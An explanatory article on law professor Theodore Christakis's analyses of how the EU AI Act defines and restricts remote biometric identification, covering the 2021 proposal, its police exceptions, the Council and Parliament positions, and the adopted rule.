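# Theodore Christakis on remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

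## Who Christakis is and what counts as remote biometric identification

Theodore Christakis is a professor of law at University Grenoble Alpes in France. He is known for his work on how European law treats facial recognition in public places, especially under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and Christakis and a colleague published a first analysis of its facial recognition rules within two weeks. Those rules depend on how the Act defines remote biometric identification (RBI). RBI means identifying a person at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database of many people. The Act bans police from using RBI live in public places, with exceptions, and puts conditions on other uses.

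Christakis directs a research chair in Grenoble on the legal and regulatory implications of AI. He has served on France's National Digital Council and its National Committee on Digital Ethics, and he is a senior fellow of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy. The Forum supported the 2022 research, which includes a statement that its conclusions are the authors' alone. Microsoft helped to organise the April 2021 workshop that led to the first analyses.

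Nearly all the texts have more than one author. The first, *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis*, by Christakis and Mathias Becuywe, also of Grenoble, appeared on the European Law Blog on 4 May 2021. A longer account of the workshop, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, followed on 27 May, and Christakis's later work credits it to him alone. Three reports titled *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (MAPFRE) appeared in May 2022. Christakis led that project and wrote the reports with Karine Bannelier, an international lawyer at the same university, and two computer scientists, Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer. The most recent text is a March 2024 paper with Theodoros Karathanasis, who has also written separately on the subject in *Biometric Data and Facial Recognition Technology in the EU*.

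### Identification, authentication and face analysis

A facial recognition system first turns the image of a face into a template, a set of measurements of the face's distinctive features. It then compares that template with one or more others and calculates how similar they are. The result is a probability, so every system makes some mistakes. The main legal categories depend on how many faces the system compares.

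Authentication is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. At an automated passport gate, a camera photographs the traveller and software checks whether the photo matches the one in the passport. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which software compares a face with a database and returns the closest matches. Police in London do this when they compare the faces of everyone walking down a street with a watchlist of wanted people.

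Face analysis software estimates something about a face, such as the person's age or mood, without comparing it with other faces. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the French start-up Datakalab offered the Paris transport operator a tool that counted how many passengers wore masks. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that the tool could not identify anyone.

The Commission's draft counted an identification system as RBI only if it worked at a distance and its user did not know beforehand whether the person would be present and identifiable. Christakis and colleagues point out that this makes RBI narrower than facial recognition, because it excludes passport gates, but also broader, because it includes systems that recognise people by gait or voice. The adopted Act drops the condition about prior knowledge and refers instead to identification without the person's active involvement.

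The law also divides RBI by timing. In real-time RBI, the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, as when street cameras alert officers while a wanted person is still walking past. Post RBI is any other RBI, as when a detective takes a still from last week's shop video and runs it against a police database. The draft counted short delays as real-time so that police could not avoid the rule by waiting a little, though the point where real-time ends was later disputed. The adopted Act keeps the division, and its general prohibition on police use applies to real-time RBI, according to Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024).

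The ban applies only in publicly accessible spaces, which are physical places open to an undetermined number of people, whether publicly or privately owned. The Commission's draft gave streets, shops and cinemas as examples, and a place could still qualify if it required a ticket or set an age limit. Homes, offices and factories normally did not qualify, and neither did online spaces.

### The law that already applied

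Two EU laws governed biometric data before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Its Article 9 prohibits them from processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with some exceptions. The facial recognition gates and payment systems that Christakis and colleagues studied relied on the exceptions for explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) of 2016 covers police and criminal justice. Its Article 10 allows police to process such data only where strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards, and in principle only where EU or national law authorises it. Police cannot rely on consent, because a person who must comply with an officer cannot choose freely.

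Christakis and colleagues distinguish three stages in how the law treats a photo of a face. The photo itself is ordinary personal data. It becomes biometric data once software turns it into a template for matching, but these extra protections, in Articles 9 and 10, do not apply until someone uses the template to identify a person. They call this scheme confusing, partly because a raw photo usually contains more information about someone than the template does. They also concede that other lawyers could read the definition differently.

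Even authentication with consent can violate the GDPR. In 2018 the region around Marseille and Nice decided to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, with the written agreement of pupils or their parents. The CNIL objected, and in February 2020 the Administrative Court of Marseille ruled against the scheme. It found that the pupils' consent was not free because they are under their school's authority, and that the region had not shown that less intrusive checks would not be enough. Christakis and Becuywe used the case to show that a facial recognition system could be illegal even where the draft AI Act did not ban it.

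### How the mapping project worked

MAPFRE began in June 2021 by complaining that journalists, activists and politicians tended to treat facial recognition as a single thing. It took its approach from a CNIL opinion of November 2019, which warned that "behind the catch-all term, there are multiple use cases" and called for a separate assessment of each use. One of the CNIL's reasons was that people's control over their data varies. A traveller who holds a passport up to a gate has much more control than a pedestrian who walks past a police camera.

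The team picked 25 cases from the EU and the UK and analysed each with the same long questionnaire. It covered who ran the system and with which database, the operator's legal basis, and whether anyone had assessed the risks beforehand or measured the results afterwards. The UK was useful because its police had used live facial recognition for years, while police in the EU had run only a few trials.

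The team favoured cases that represented different uses and allowed comparison between countries, as well as cases with public documents, court rulings or opinions from data protection authorities. This selection is sensible for studying how the law works in practice, but it is a poor guide to how common each use is, and it probably leaves out quiet deployments that no regulator examined. The reports closely follow the reasoning of the CNIL, which Castelluccia joined as a member in August 2021, after the work had started. According to the reports, he carried out the research independently of that role.

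The classification table in the second report, by Christakis and colleagues, sorts uses by the number of faces on each side of the comparison and by the operator's purpose. In simplified form:

| Use | Faces captured | Faces compared with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access with a passport or badge | One | One | Automated passport gates in France |
| Access by face alone | One | Many | Entry to the Molenbeek football stadium in Belgium |
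| Search for one person | One | Many | A suspect's photo run against the French police file TAJ |
| Large-scale matching | Everyone present | Usually many | Watchlist cameras used by London police |
| Tracking | Everyone present | One or a few | A trial proposed for the Nice Carnival |
| Face analysis | One or more | None | Counting masks on public transport |

The stadium entrance and the police search both compare one face with many, but they have very different consequences for the person concerned. This is why Christakis and his co-authors classify systems by purpose as well as by technology. They left timing out of the table, although the draft Act relied on it, because they thought a system's scale often mattered more than whether it ran live.

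### What a ban on "biometric recognition" would cover

The authors applied this classification to the calls for a ban, which were worded differently. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that automatically recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". That November, Germany's new coalition government agreed that EU law should rule out "biometric recognition in public spaces".

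In the third report, Christakis and colleagues warn that such wording would affect much more than police surveillance. An airport is a publicly accessible space, and a passport gate recognises travellers by a biometric feature, so a law against biometric recognition in public spaces would probably outlaw the gate. It would probably also outlaw face payments in shops and stadium entry by face, even for people who had agreed to the system and could have used another entrance. A ban on RBI in the same places should not affect these uses, because someone who steps up to a gate to prove who they are is not being identified remotely. Christakis and colleagues ask policymakers to be sure they intend these wider effects before proposing the broader wording. They do not argue that every gate should be legal, and their account of the French schools shows why.

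This is a persuasive reading of the words, but it is less certain that supporters of a ban wanted what the words implied. The data protection authorities made their call right after a paragraph only about live identification by police, and Christakis and colleagues themselves wondered whether the authorities had meant to include passport gates. One sentence exempting authentication would also have fixed the problem. When the European Parliament voted for a ban in June 2023, it used the narrower term, RBI.

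A gate that works by face alone is a harder case. It has no passport or badge to check against, so it searches a database of everyone who has enrolled, which is technically identification. Christakis and colleagues asked in a footnote whether the law needed a category of "non-remote biometric identification", but left the question open. The adopted Act largely answers it, because a person who stops at a gate and presents their face is actively involved, which takes most such gates outside the definition of RBI.

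Campaigners for a ban replied that they had never targeted passport gates, only biometric mass surveillance. *Facial recognition in European cities*, from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, defines this as processing people's biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted manner". Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by dozens of NGOs, uses almost the same words. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, gives the fullest version of the reply. EDRi accepts that unlocking a phone or using a passport gate can be lawful if people give real consent, have an alternative and keep their data secure. It objects to systems that scan everyone who comes into view, because people can refuse consent only by staying away.

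EDRi considers a system remote if it works at a distance, so that it can scan several people at once, and some of them may not know. In the guide's first airport example, a passenger enrols at home and later looks into a kiosk that scans only the person in front of it. This is identification, but it is not remote. In the second, the airport puts cameras on the ceiling to pick out anyone who has not enrolled. This system is remote because it scans everybody. EDRi wanted the Act to state this test explicitly and to add that neither a warning sign nor prior enrolment exempts a system from the ban.

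This is close to the distinction that Christakis and his co-authors had drawn eight months earlier, and it also covers gates that work by face alone, which theirs did not address. Their warning was fair when they gave it, because in August 2021 EDRi had asked for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, which as worded would have covered passport gates. By 2023 the disagreement was over EDRi's demands that the ban cover companies and local councils as well as police, include recordings as well as live video, and have no exceptions. None of those demands would ban passport gates, so criticizing the wording does not rebut them.

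## What the Commission's 2021 proposal banned, and who was to decide on a full ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited police from using real-time RBI in public places, but it let each member state make exceptions for three purposes. This use was on a short list of AI practices that the Commission considered unacceptable. The ban applied only if four conditions were met: the identification was remote, it happened in real time, the place was publicly accessible, and the purpose was law enforcement.

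Whether a use counts as law enforcement depends largely on who carries it out. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that reproduces the proposal, defines law enforcement as what law enforcement authorities do to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, carry out criminal penalties or protect public security. A private body counts as such an authority if a state has given it public powers for these tasks.

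The ban also covered only the use of RBI, not its sale. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, technology law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out that European companies could still sell systems to oppressive governments abroad even if using those systems in the EU would be illegal.

### The three exceptions

Police could use live RBI where it was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

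- finding specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting someone who had committed a serious offence or was suspected of one.

A serious offence had to belong to one of the 32 categories in the EU law on the European arrest warrant, which member states use to hand suspects over to each other. The categories include terrorism and murder, but also fraud and counterfeiting. The Commission acknowledged in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that live RBI would be necessary far more often for some of these offences than for others, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*.

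The offence also had to carry a custodial sentence with a "maximum period of at least three years", meaning the longest sentence that national law allows. An offence punishable by anything from a fine to five years in prison would therefore qualify, even if most offenders were only fined. On the European Law Blog, Christakis and Becuywe described the threshold as a custodial sentence of at least three years, which a reader could mistake for a minimum sentence. Since penalties differ between countries, the same conduct could justify live RBI in one member state but not in another. The adopted Act raised the figure to four years (European Commission, *Recital 33*).

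In its slides *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, the European Commission interpreted the exceptions fairly broadly. The search for victims could include missing people whenever police could not rule out a crime. The exception for threats to life could cover a vulnerable missing person who urgently needed medication. Police looking for a suspect did not need a European arrest warrant, because the proposal used only the list of offences from the law on those warrants.

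Police also had to get prior authorisation for each use by sending a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. It could approve the request only if objective evidence or clear indications showed that the use was necessary and proportionate. It had to weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights the system affected. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people sought. In urgent cases police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use, but the recitals limited this to situations where getting it beforehand was objectively impossible.

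Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it unclear what counted as one use. An authorisation might cover a search for one child or for everyone on a national list of missing children. They added that the proposal did not explicitly require anyone to publish how many authorisations were issued, so the public would struggle to find out.

### The workshop behind the analysis

Christakis and Becuywe developed their reading at a workshop on 26 April 2021, five days after the Commission published the proposal. Their university chair organised it with Microsoft under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The workshop report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, credits Christakis, Becuywe and the chair's "AI-Regulation Team".

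The workshop report lists 30 participants. Five were from the Commission, four from Microsoft and three from the Belgian federal police. Others came from Europol, the CNIL, the EU's fundamental rights agency, the French and European Parliaments, several universities and Idemia, a company that sells facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch was the only campaigning organisation on the list. NGOs from the Reclaim Your Face campaign were also invited but could not attend.

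This made the workshop useful for learning what the Commission intended but poorly suited to testing the case for a full ban. The Chatham House rule also makes the report harder to use as evidence, because readers cannot tell whether an explanation came from a Commission official or a company with a product to sell. When Christakis and Becuywe write that "participants agreed" on a point, they are describing a group that included few of the people most likely to disagree.

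### What the ban added to existing police law

Article 10 of the LED already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but Christakis and Becuywe thought the proposal clearly added to this. The proposal entirely prohibited some uses, such as identifying people at a protest or looking for someone suspected of an offence outside the 32 categories. More importantly, it required a court or independent authority to approve each use, a procedure that did not yet exist in law.

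Some workshop participants were less impressed by the ban itself, since EU law already prohibited live RBI by police in principle. The workshop report partly agrees. It repeats the blog post's point about protests and minor offences, but adds that the strict necessity test arguably already dealt with such uses to some extent. Prior authorisation is the stronger reason to think the proposal added to existing law, because Article 10 set a standard for police to meet but did not require anyone outside the force to approve each use in advance.

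### Five uses outside the ban

The workshop participants agreed that the ban did not cover five kinds of use, which Christakis and Becuywe set out in both texts. Each kind of use fails to meet at least one of the four conditions.

| Use outside the ban | Condition not met | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI by public bodies for other purposes | Law enforcement | A local council speeding up entry to a venue |
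| Real-time RBI by private companies | Law enforcement | A shop looking for known shoplifters |
| Post RBI, including by police | Real time | Identifying a burglar from a video still |
| RBI in places closed to the public | Publicly accessible space | Live cameras inside a factory |
| Facial recognition that is not RBI | Remote identification | Comparing a traveller with a passport photo |

The GDPR or the LED still applied to all of these uses, and the proposal placed separate requirements on the makers of RBI systems.

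Whether the ban applied depended largely on who operated the system. A supermarket that scans every shopper live and remotely, in a publicly accessible space, falls outside the ban only because it is not a law enforcement authority. If police ran the same cameras to catch the same shoplifters, the ban would apply.

The supermarket would still have had trouble with the GDPR. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that, unless a proportionate national law authorised the scanning, the shop would in practice need valid consent from everyone it scanned, which they call effectively impossible to get. The gap in the ban was therefore smaller than it looks, but enforcing the GDPR meant examining each scheme under general rules, as had happened with the French schools.

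The EU's data protection authorities objected to the scope of the ban. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, published on 18 June 2021, they argued that private security firms' use of remote biometric identification threatens privacy in the same way as police use.

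Christakis and Becuywe give the example of a football club that scans arriving fans for people with stadium bans, which is in the same position as the supermarket. The European Commission's slides treat stadiums as publicly accessible, but they leave identity checks at a venue's entrance to the LED, including checks against lists of excluded people. Police could therefore check fans one by one at the turnstile, but using live cameras to scan the stands for a wanted person would fall under the ban. The club itself might count as a law enforcement authority if national law gave it public powers to enforce stadium bans that courts had imposed as criminal penalties. Christakis and Becuywe mention this qualification for private companies in general, but do not consider what it would mean for stadiums.

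Their example of a protest needs more qualification. Police could not scan a march just to find out who was taking part, because that was not one of the three permitted purposes. But if national law allowed it and a judge approved, they could scan the same march for a terrorism suspect, and the system would process the face of everyone who walked past. They could also film the march and identify people from the recording later, because the ban did not cover "post" remote biometric identification.

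The EDPB and EDPS used the same example to criticise the distinction between real-time and post RBI, arguing that identifying protesters afterwards could seriously discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. They also asked why a delay should make identification less harmful when a mass system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. This is a strong objection, since someone deciding whether to join a march may face much the same consequences if identified a day later.

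### Could the proposal weaken existing protection?

Workshop participants described the ban as lex specialis, a specific rule that takes precedence over the general rule in Article 10 of the LED. Recital 23 of the proposal supports this reading. Police who wanted to use live RBI in public had to meet the new conditions and could not rely on Article 10 alone. They also needed a national law, because the proposal itself did not authorise the use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius took the same view and cited Christakis and Becuywe.

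Christakis and Becuywe add that police would still have to comply with Article 10. The recital is less clear, because it describes the new rules as regulating these uses "in an exhaustive manner", which could mean that they replaced Article 10. Whether Article 10 still applied probably made little difference, since Article 5 repeated the test of strict necessity. Still, the EDPB and EDPS wanted the first article of the Act to state that data protection law applied to all personal data processed under it.

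Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, raised a more serious concern that the ban might sometimes be weaker than the existing controls in the GDPR and the LED (*The EU AI Act*, 2022). If the Act was a "maximum harmonisation" law, which prevents member states from adopting stricter rules, it could reduce the protection against biometric surveillance that national laws already gave.

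Edwards partly answers this concern herself by noting that member states could be stricter about live RBI by police, either by banning it completely or by allowing only some of the exceptions. She considers this the only part of the Act where they had that freedom. Recital 24 also kept the GDPR and the LED in force for uses outside the ban. Her concern is therefore strongest for national laws that went further than EU data protection law, such as a law against RBI in shops. Under Recital 1, member states could not restrict the use of AI unless the Act explicitly allowed it, and the proposal did not explicitly allow them to restrict private companies' use of RBI.

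### Who was to decide on a full ban?

Before the proposal, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had told the Commission that facial recognition in public places could be justified for security reasons under strict conditions. In the Commission's public consultation on its earlier policy paper on AI, 28% of respondents supported a general ban in public spaces, while 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems there.

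Christakis and Becuywe argued that the Commission had responded by handing much of the decision to member states. Their argument has three premises:

1. Member states gave the EU powers over data protection and fundamental rights, but they kept national security, identity checks and most of the responsibility for fighting crime and maintaining public order.
2. The proposal banned live RBI by police by default.
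3. Each member state could pass rules to use some or all of the exceptions, or do nothing and keep the full ban.

Christakis and Becuywe concluded that the Commission was trying "to a certain degree" to "nationalise" the debate. In their blog post, they introduced this conclusion with "It is our understanding". The workshop report, published about three weeks later, omits that hedge but gives no new evidence. The point about powers came from workshop participants, and Christakis and Becuywe accepted it as a probable reason why the Commission did not treat police RBI purely as a data protection matter.

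The premise about powers is right about national security. In November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021), where national governments negotiate EU laws, added an explicit exclusion for it to the draft, citing the EU treaties. For ordinary policing, however, the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal bases the limits on RBI on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns data protection. The LED rests on the same article. The workshop report mentions this legal basis in a note but does not discuss its implications. If the EU could use Article 16 to ban live police RBI for all but three purposes, it is hard to see why it could not have banned it for those three as well.

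The EDPB and EDPS also evidently thought the EU could adopt a full ban. In their joint opinion, they agreed that Article 16 is a proper basis for rules that have data protection as an essential aim, and they asked the EU to adopt a general ban. They did not discuss whether the treaties would allow one, so the opinion does not settle the legal question. On the Grenoble chair's website, *EDPS and EDPB’s Joint Opinion on European Commission AI Act Proposals* quotes the heads of both bodies calling a general ban "the necessary starting point". Politics is a more likely explanation for the Commission's choice than a lack of power, because several governments wanted police to have the technology and the Council had to agree to the law.

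The premise about a default ban is accurate for states bound by the rules. If such a state passed no law to use the exceptions, its police could not use live RBI in public for law enforcement. Denmark was not bound because of its opt-out from EU justice policy, and Ireland's opt-out covered some police and judicial cooperation. Critics also doubted that the ban would mean much in states that used the exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS expected that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the systems continuously, and EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* argued that a rule with so many caveats could scarcely be called a prohibition.

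Member states could be stricter than the proposal, but they could not add a fourth exception or drop prior authorisation, which is why the qualifier "to a certain degree" matters. Even this limited freedom fits badly with the Commission's reasons for the Act. The Commission had chosen a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, partly to make the prohibitions uniform, and it warned that diverging national rules would not protect fundamental rights effectively. Christakis and Becuywe were right that the Commission made an unusual concession to member states on police use of remote biometric identification, but the treaties probably did not require this.

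### National rules without EU review

A state that wanted to use the exceptions had to lay down detailed rules in "national law", but Christakis and Becuywe noted that the proposal did not define the term, which they called "clearly an oversight". It could mean only an act of parliament, or it could also include a decree by a prime minister or interior minister. Workshop participants pointed to a recital of the LED, under which national law need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, as long as the rules are clear, precise and foreseeable. This reading supplies a definition but weakens the idea of a national debate, because in some countries the government might have been able to lift the ban without a parliamentary vote.

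Leaving the decision to member states also meant that authorities in different countries could apply the same test differently. An earlier draft, which Politico obtained on 13 April 2021, contained rules meant to prevent this. The authority deciding on a request would have had to publish a summary of the planned use and give the public at least 15 working days to comment. It would also have had to send its draft decision to the EDPB and a new European AI Board, which would have issued recommendations to keep decisions consistent. A passage in brackets would have let these bodies object within 10 working days. Christakis and Becuywe took this as a sign that the Commission had originally planned a significant role for EU bodies.

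The published proposal contained none of this. According to the workshop participants, the procedure had seemed too burdensome and complicated, and the leaked text was only one of dozens of drafts. They thought the risk of inconsistent decisions was limited because national data protection authorities meet often at the EDPB and work closely together. This is reasonable where a data protection authority approves the use, but the proposal also let states give that task to courts, and judges do not coordinate through the EDPB. Verfassungsblog later criticised the adopted rules on real-time RBI for a lack of harmonisation.

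## Live identification by police: the negotiations and the final rule

The Commission's proposal needed the agreement of both the Council of the EU and the European Parliament to become law. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, would have given police more freedom to use live identification than the Commission had proposed. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 for a complete ban.

Christakis and Karathanasis (2024) describe both positions in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* and conclude that the Commission's proposal "prevailed". The paper was published in March, shortly before Parliament's final vote on the Act. It is mainly about how to draw the Act's risk levels as a pyramid, so it has only a few paragraphs on live identification, which are more descriptive than argumentative. These paragraphs describe the general direction of each position correctly, but some details do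 not match the official texts.

### The Council's wider exceptions

Christakis and Karathanasis write that the Council extended the exceptions for law enforcement. They give the example of identity checks, in which police, border and asylum officers could have used "the relevant systems" to identify someone who refused to say who they were or could not prove it. Because the passage is about live RBI, readers will probably take "the relevant systems" to mean live RBI.

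The official text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is more limited. Under recital 19, officers should be able to use "information systems" to check the identity of a person who is present, without prior authorisation under the Act. An officer who stops someone and compares their face with a police file is checking one person, not scanning a crowd. Without the recital, however, a lawyer could argue that checking someone who refuses to cooperate is RBI, because that person is not actively involved. The recital clarifies where the ban ends and does not add a fourth exception. Recital 33 of the adopted Act contains almost the same words.

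The Council made its real extensions in Article 5, where it dropped the condition that a threat to life or safety must be imminent and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. It also let member states add to the 32 categories of offence any others that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. A state whose law set such a sentence for burglary could then have allowed live RBI to find a burglar.

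Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, mention the added offences but conclude that the Council did not meaningfully depart from the Commission's proposal. This understates the change, because the EU's list of offences would no longer have set the limit. Christakis and Karathanasis are more accurate in saying that the Council extended the exceptions, though their example is poor.

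The Council made the ban stricter in one respect by extending it to anyone using live RBI on behalf of the police. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas explain that this brought in private bodies without public powers of their own. A security company hired by the police would have had to follow the same rules as officers.

As Christakis and Karathanasis report, the Council did not count prisons and border control areas as publicly accessible spaces. They infer that officers could have used live remote biometric identification there. The ban would not have applied, but data protection law would have, including the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test for police.

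### Parliament's complete ban

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its official summary of the vote lists real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces among the prohibited practices, with no exceptions and no restriction to police. The ban would also have applied to a supermarket looking for shoplifters or a local council managing a queue. Christakis and Karathanasis call it a complete ban but do not mention that it covered every user, although this would have closed the largest gap in the Commission's version. Parliament also wanted to prohibit most identification from recordings.

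MEPs kept the ban on the day of the vote. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* that they rejected amendments on remote biometric identification from the European People's Party, the main centre-right group.

### The December 2023 deal

Parliament and Council negotiated in five trilogues and reached a deal at the last one, held from 6 to 8 December 2023. Parliament gave up its complete ban. Agence Europe described this as a gain for the Council on a key issue for Parliament.

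In January 2024, the Council's presidency explained the deal to national ambassadors in a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024). According to the note, the list of prohibited practices followed a revised negotiating mandate that the ambassadors had approved the week before the last trilogue. The Council also secured an urgency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it has passed a conformity assessment. In return for its police exceptions, it accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement. The presidency was asking governments to approve the deal, so it had a reason to stress what the Council had won.

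Parliament's press release on the deal described narrow exceptions for finding victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, preventing a specific and present terrorist threat, and finding people suspected of listed crimes. Parliament also said that use would need prior judicial authorisation. The adopted law is broader on every point except the search for suspects. Police can also search for missing persons and respond to threats to life unrelated to terrorism, a terrorist threat can be foreseeable rather than present, and an independent administrative authority can approve the use instead of a court.

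### The three permitted purposes

The ban is now in Article 5(1)(h), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces with its recitals in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The table compares its exceptions with those in the two earlier versions that had any.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Specific potential victims of crime | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
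| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks | Specific and substantial threats to life, health, safety or critical infrastructure; terrorist attacks | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety; genuine threats of a terrorist attack, present or foreseeable |
| Suspects | 32 categories of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | The same, plus other offences with a maximum of at least five years | Offences in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
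| Urgent use | Request authorisation during or after use | Request it during use | Request it within 24 hours |

Annex II is a shorter list based on the 32 categories. When Parliament announced the deal, its examples included terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery and environmental crime.

### A search for an abducted child

Suppose someone has abducted a child, and a witness saw the two of them board a train. Police want to connect the cameras at the next large railway station to software that compares every passing face with the child's photo. The station is open to the public, the comparison is immediate and the purpose is law enforcement, so the search is illegal unless the police meet all the conditions in Article 5.

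Police can use live remote biometric identification (RBI) to find abduction victims only if their country already has a law that allows it. The country must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. Without such a law, officers can watch the camera feeds themselves but cannot run the RBI software.

Before using the system, the police must also assess how it could affect people's rights (a fundamental rights impact assessment) and register it in an EU database. In an emergency they can register it later, but Article 5 makes no such exception for the assessment. A force that wants to react to an abduction within minutes therefore has to prepare the assessment in advance.

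The police then send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They need objective evidence or clear indications, and the witness's statement might be enough. The authority weighs the harm to the child if the police do not use the system against the consequences for everyone who walks past the cameras. It can approve only what is strictly necessary in duration, area and people. For example, it might allow the system at this one station until the last train of the evening, with only the child's photo in the database. If the police also want to look for the kidnapper, they must rely on the exception for suspects, and national law must allow live RBI for kidnapping.

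If the train arrives in ten minutes, the police may not get a decision in time. They can then start immediately, provided they keep the use to the absolute minimum and request authorisation within 24 hours, explaining why they could not do so earlier. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the captured data and all results. Recital 35 exempts material that police lawfully acquired under other laws, so they might be able to keep ordinary security footage from the station.

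If the software reports a match on one of the platforms, officers could not arrest the adult holding the child's hand just because of the match. Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output. Officers would have to go to the platform and find out who the two people are. Once they had found the child, the search would no longer be necessary.

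Each time the police use live identification, they must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. These authorities send the Commission annual reports that include the number of requests decided by courts and other bodies, and the results. The Commission then publishes its own annual report. This partly answers Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's criticism that the public would struggle to find such numbers. However, the reports use aggregated data and leave out sensitive operational details, so the public may still learn little about any particular search.

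Nobody asks the other passengers for their consent at any point in this procedure. The Act allows police to use the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This should prevent police from identifying everyone else in the station, but the software still has to process everyone's face to find the child.

### Did the Commission's proposal prevail?

Christakis and Karathanasis claim that the Commission's proposal prevailed and that the negotiators tightened the restrictions on its exceptions. The first claim is clearly right as regards Parliament, which wanted no exceptions. The adopted Act keeps the Commission's structure of a ban on police use, three permitted purposes, prior authorisation and a choice for each member state, which Christakis and Becuywe had described as partly "nationalising" the debate.

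The final rule is also closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Council's position, though by a smaller margin. It drops the Council's extra offences and again requires threats to life to be imminent. Under recital 33, disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it creates such a threat. The Council did keep its passage on identity checks, and the exception for suspects largely follows its wording. That exception lets police locate or identify a person to investigate, prosecute or carry out a penalty. These changes are compatible with the presidency's statement that the final text followed the Council's mandate, because that mandate was the revised one of late 2023. By then, governments had given up their broadest demands from the year before.

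The claim that restrictions became tighter is true for suspects, since the list of offences is shorter and the sentence threshold higher. It is also true for procedure, since the 2021 proposal did not have the 24-hour deadline, the impact assessment or the annual reports. It is less certain how much these requirements will restrict police. The Council of the European Union described the Act's general duty to assess effects on fundamental rights as a "light version" that was "relatively easy to comply with".

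The negotiations widened at least one exception. The 2021 proposal mentioned missing children as an example of potential crime victims, whereas the Act allows a search for any missing person, such as an adult with dementia who has wandered away from home, whether or not police suspect a crime. For terrorism, the Act requires only a foreseeable threat. This may be looser than the proposal, which did not make clear whether a terrorist attack had to be "imminent", as other threats did.

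Christakis and Karathanasis also misstate the Commission's threshold as a minimum sentence of three years. It was a maximum sentence of at least three years, which the Act raised to four. The new threshold is therefore stricter, as they conclude, but their description of the old one would imply the opposite, because far more offences can lead to four years in prison than must lead to three.

### Objections from both sides

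Amnesty International (2023) welcomed Parliament's vote and argued that no technical or legal fix could make RBI compatible with human rights. It wanted the Act to ban the development, sale and export of such systems as well as their use, but the adopted Act, like the proposal, bans only their use. Amnesty's position would rule out the search for the child in the station, even if a judge carefully limited it.

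Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas object to a complete ban because, they argue, Parliament's version would have prevented police from using live identification to stop terrorist attacks or find missing people, especially children. They give no figures on how often it has done either, so the size of the loss is unknown. But supporters of a complete ban have to accept that police could not use live identification even when a child's life was in danger.

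The example of the missing child, however, justifies only part of what the adopted Act allows. Parliament could have met this objection with a single exception for victims and missing people. Searching for suspects is different because, as the EDPB and EDPS had warned, there are so many of them. To address this, the Act limits the time, place and people covered by each authorisation, but not how many authorisations a police force can obtain. If courts approved one request after another for the same station, passengers there could be scanned almost permanently. Whether that happens will depend on how strictly courts and other authorities apply the necessity test.

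Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas also ask why the Commission seemed to trust private companies more than the police, since the ban did not apply to companies. The adopted Act keeps this difference, but the GDPR still applies to companies. According to recital 39, data protection authorities have already used the GDPR to prohibit RBI outside law enforcement.

### Guidance and national choices

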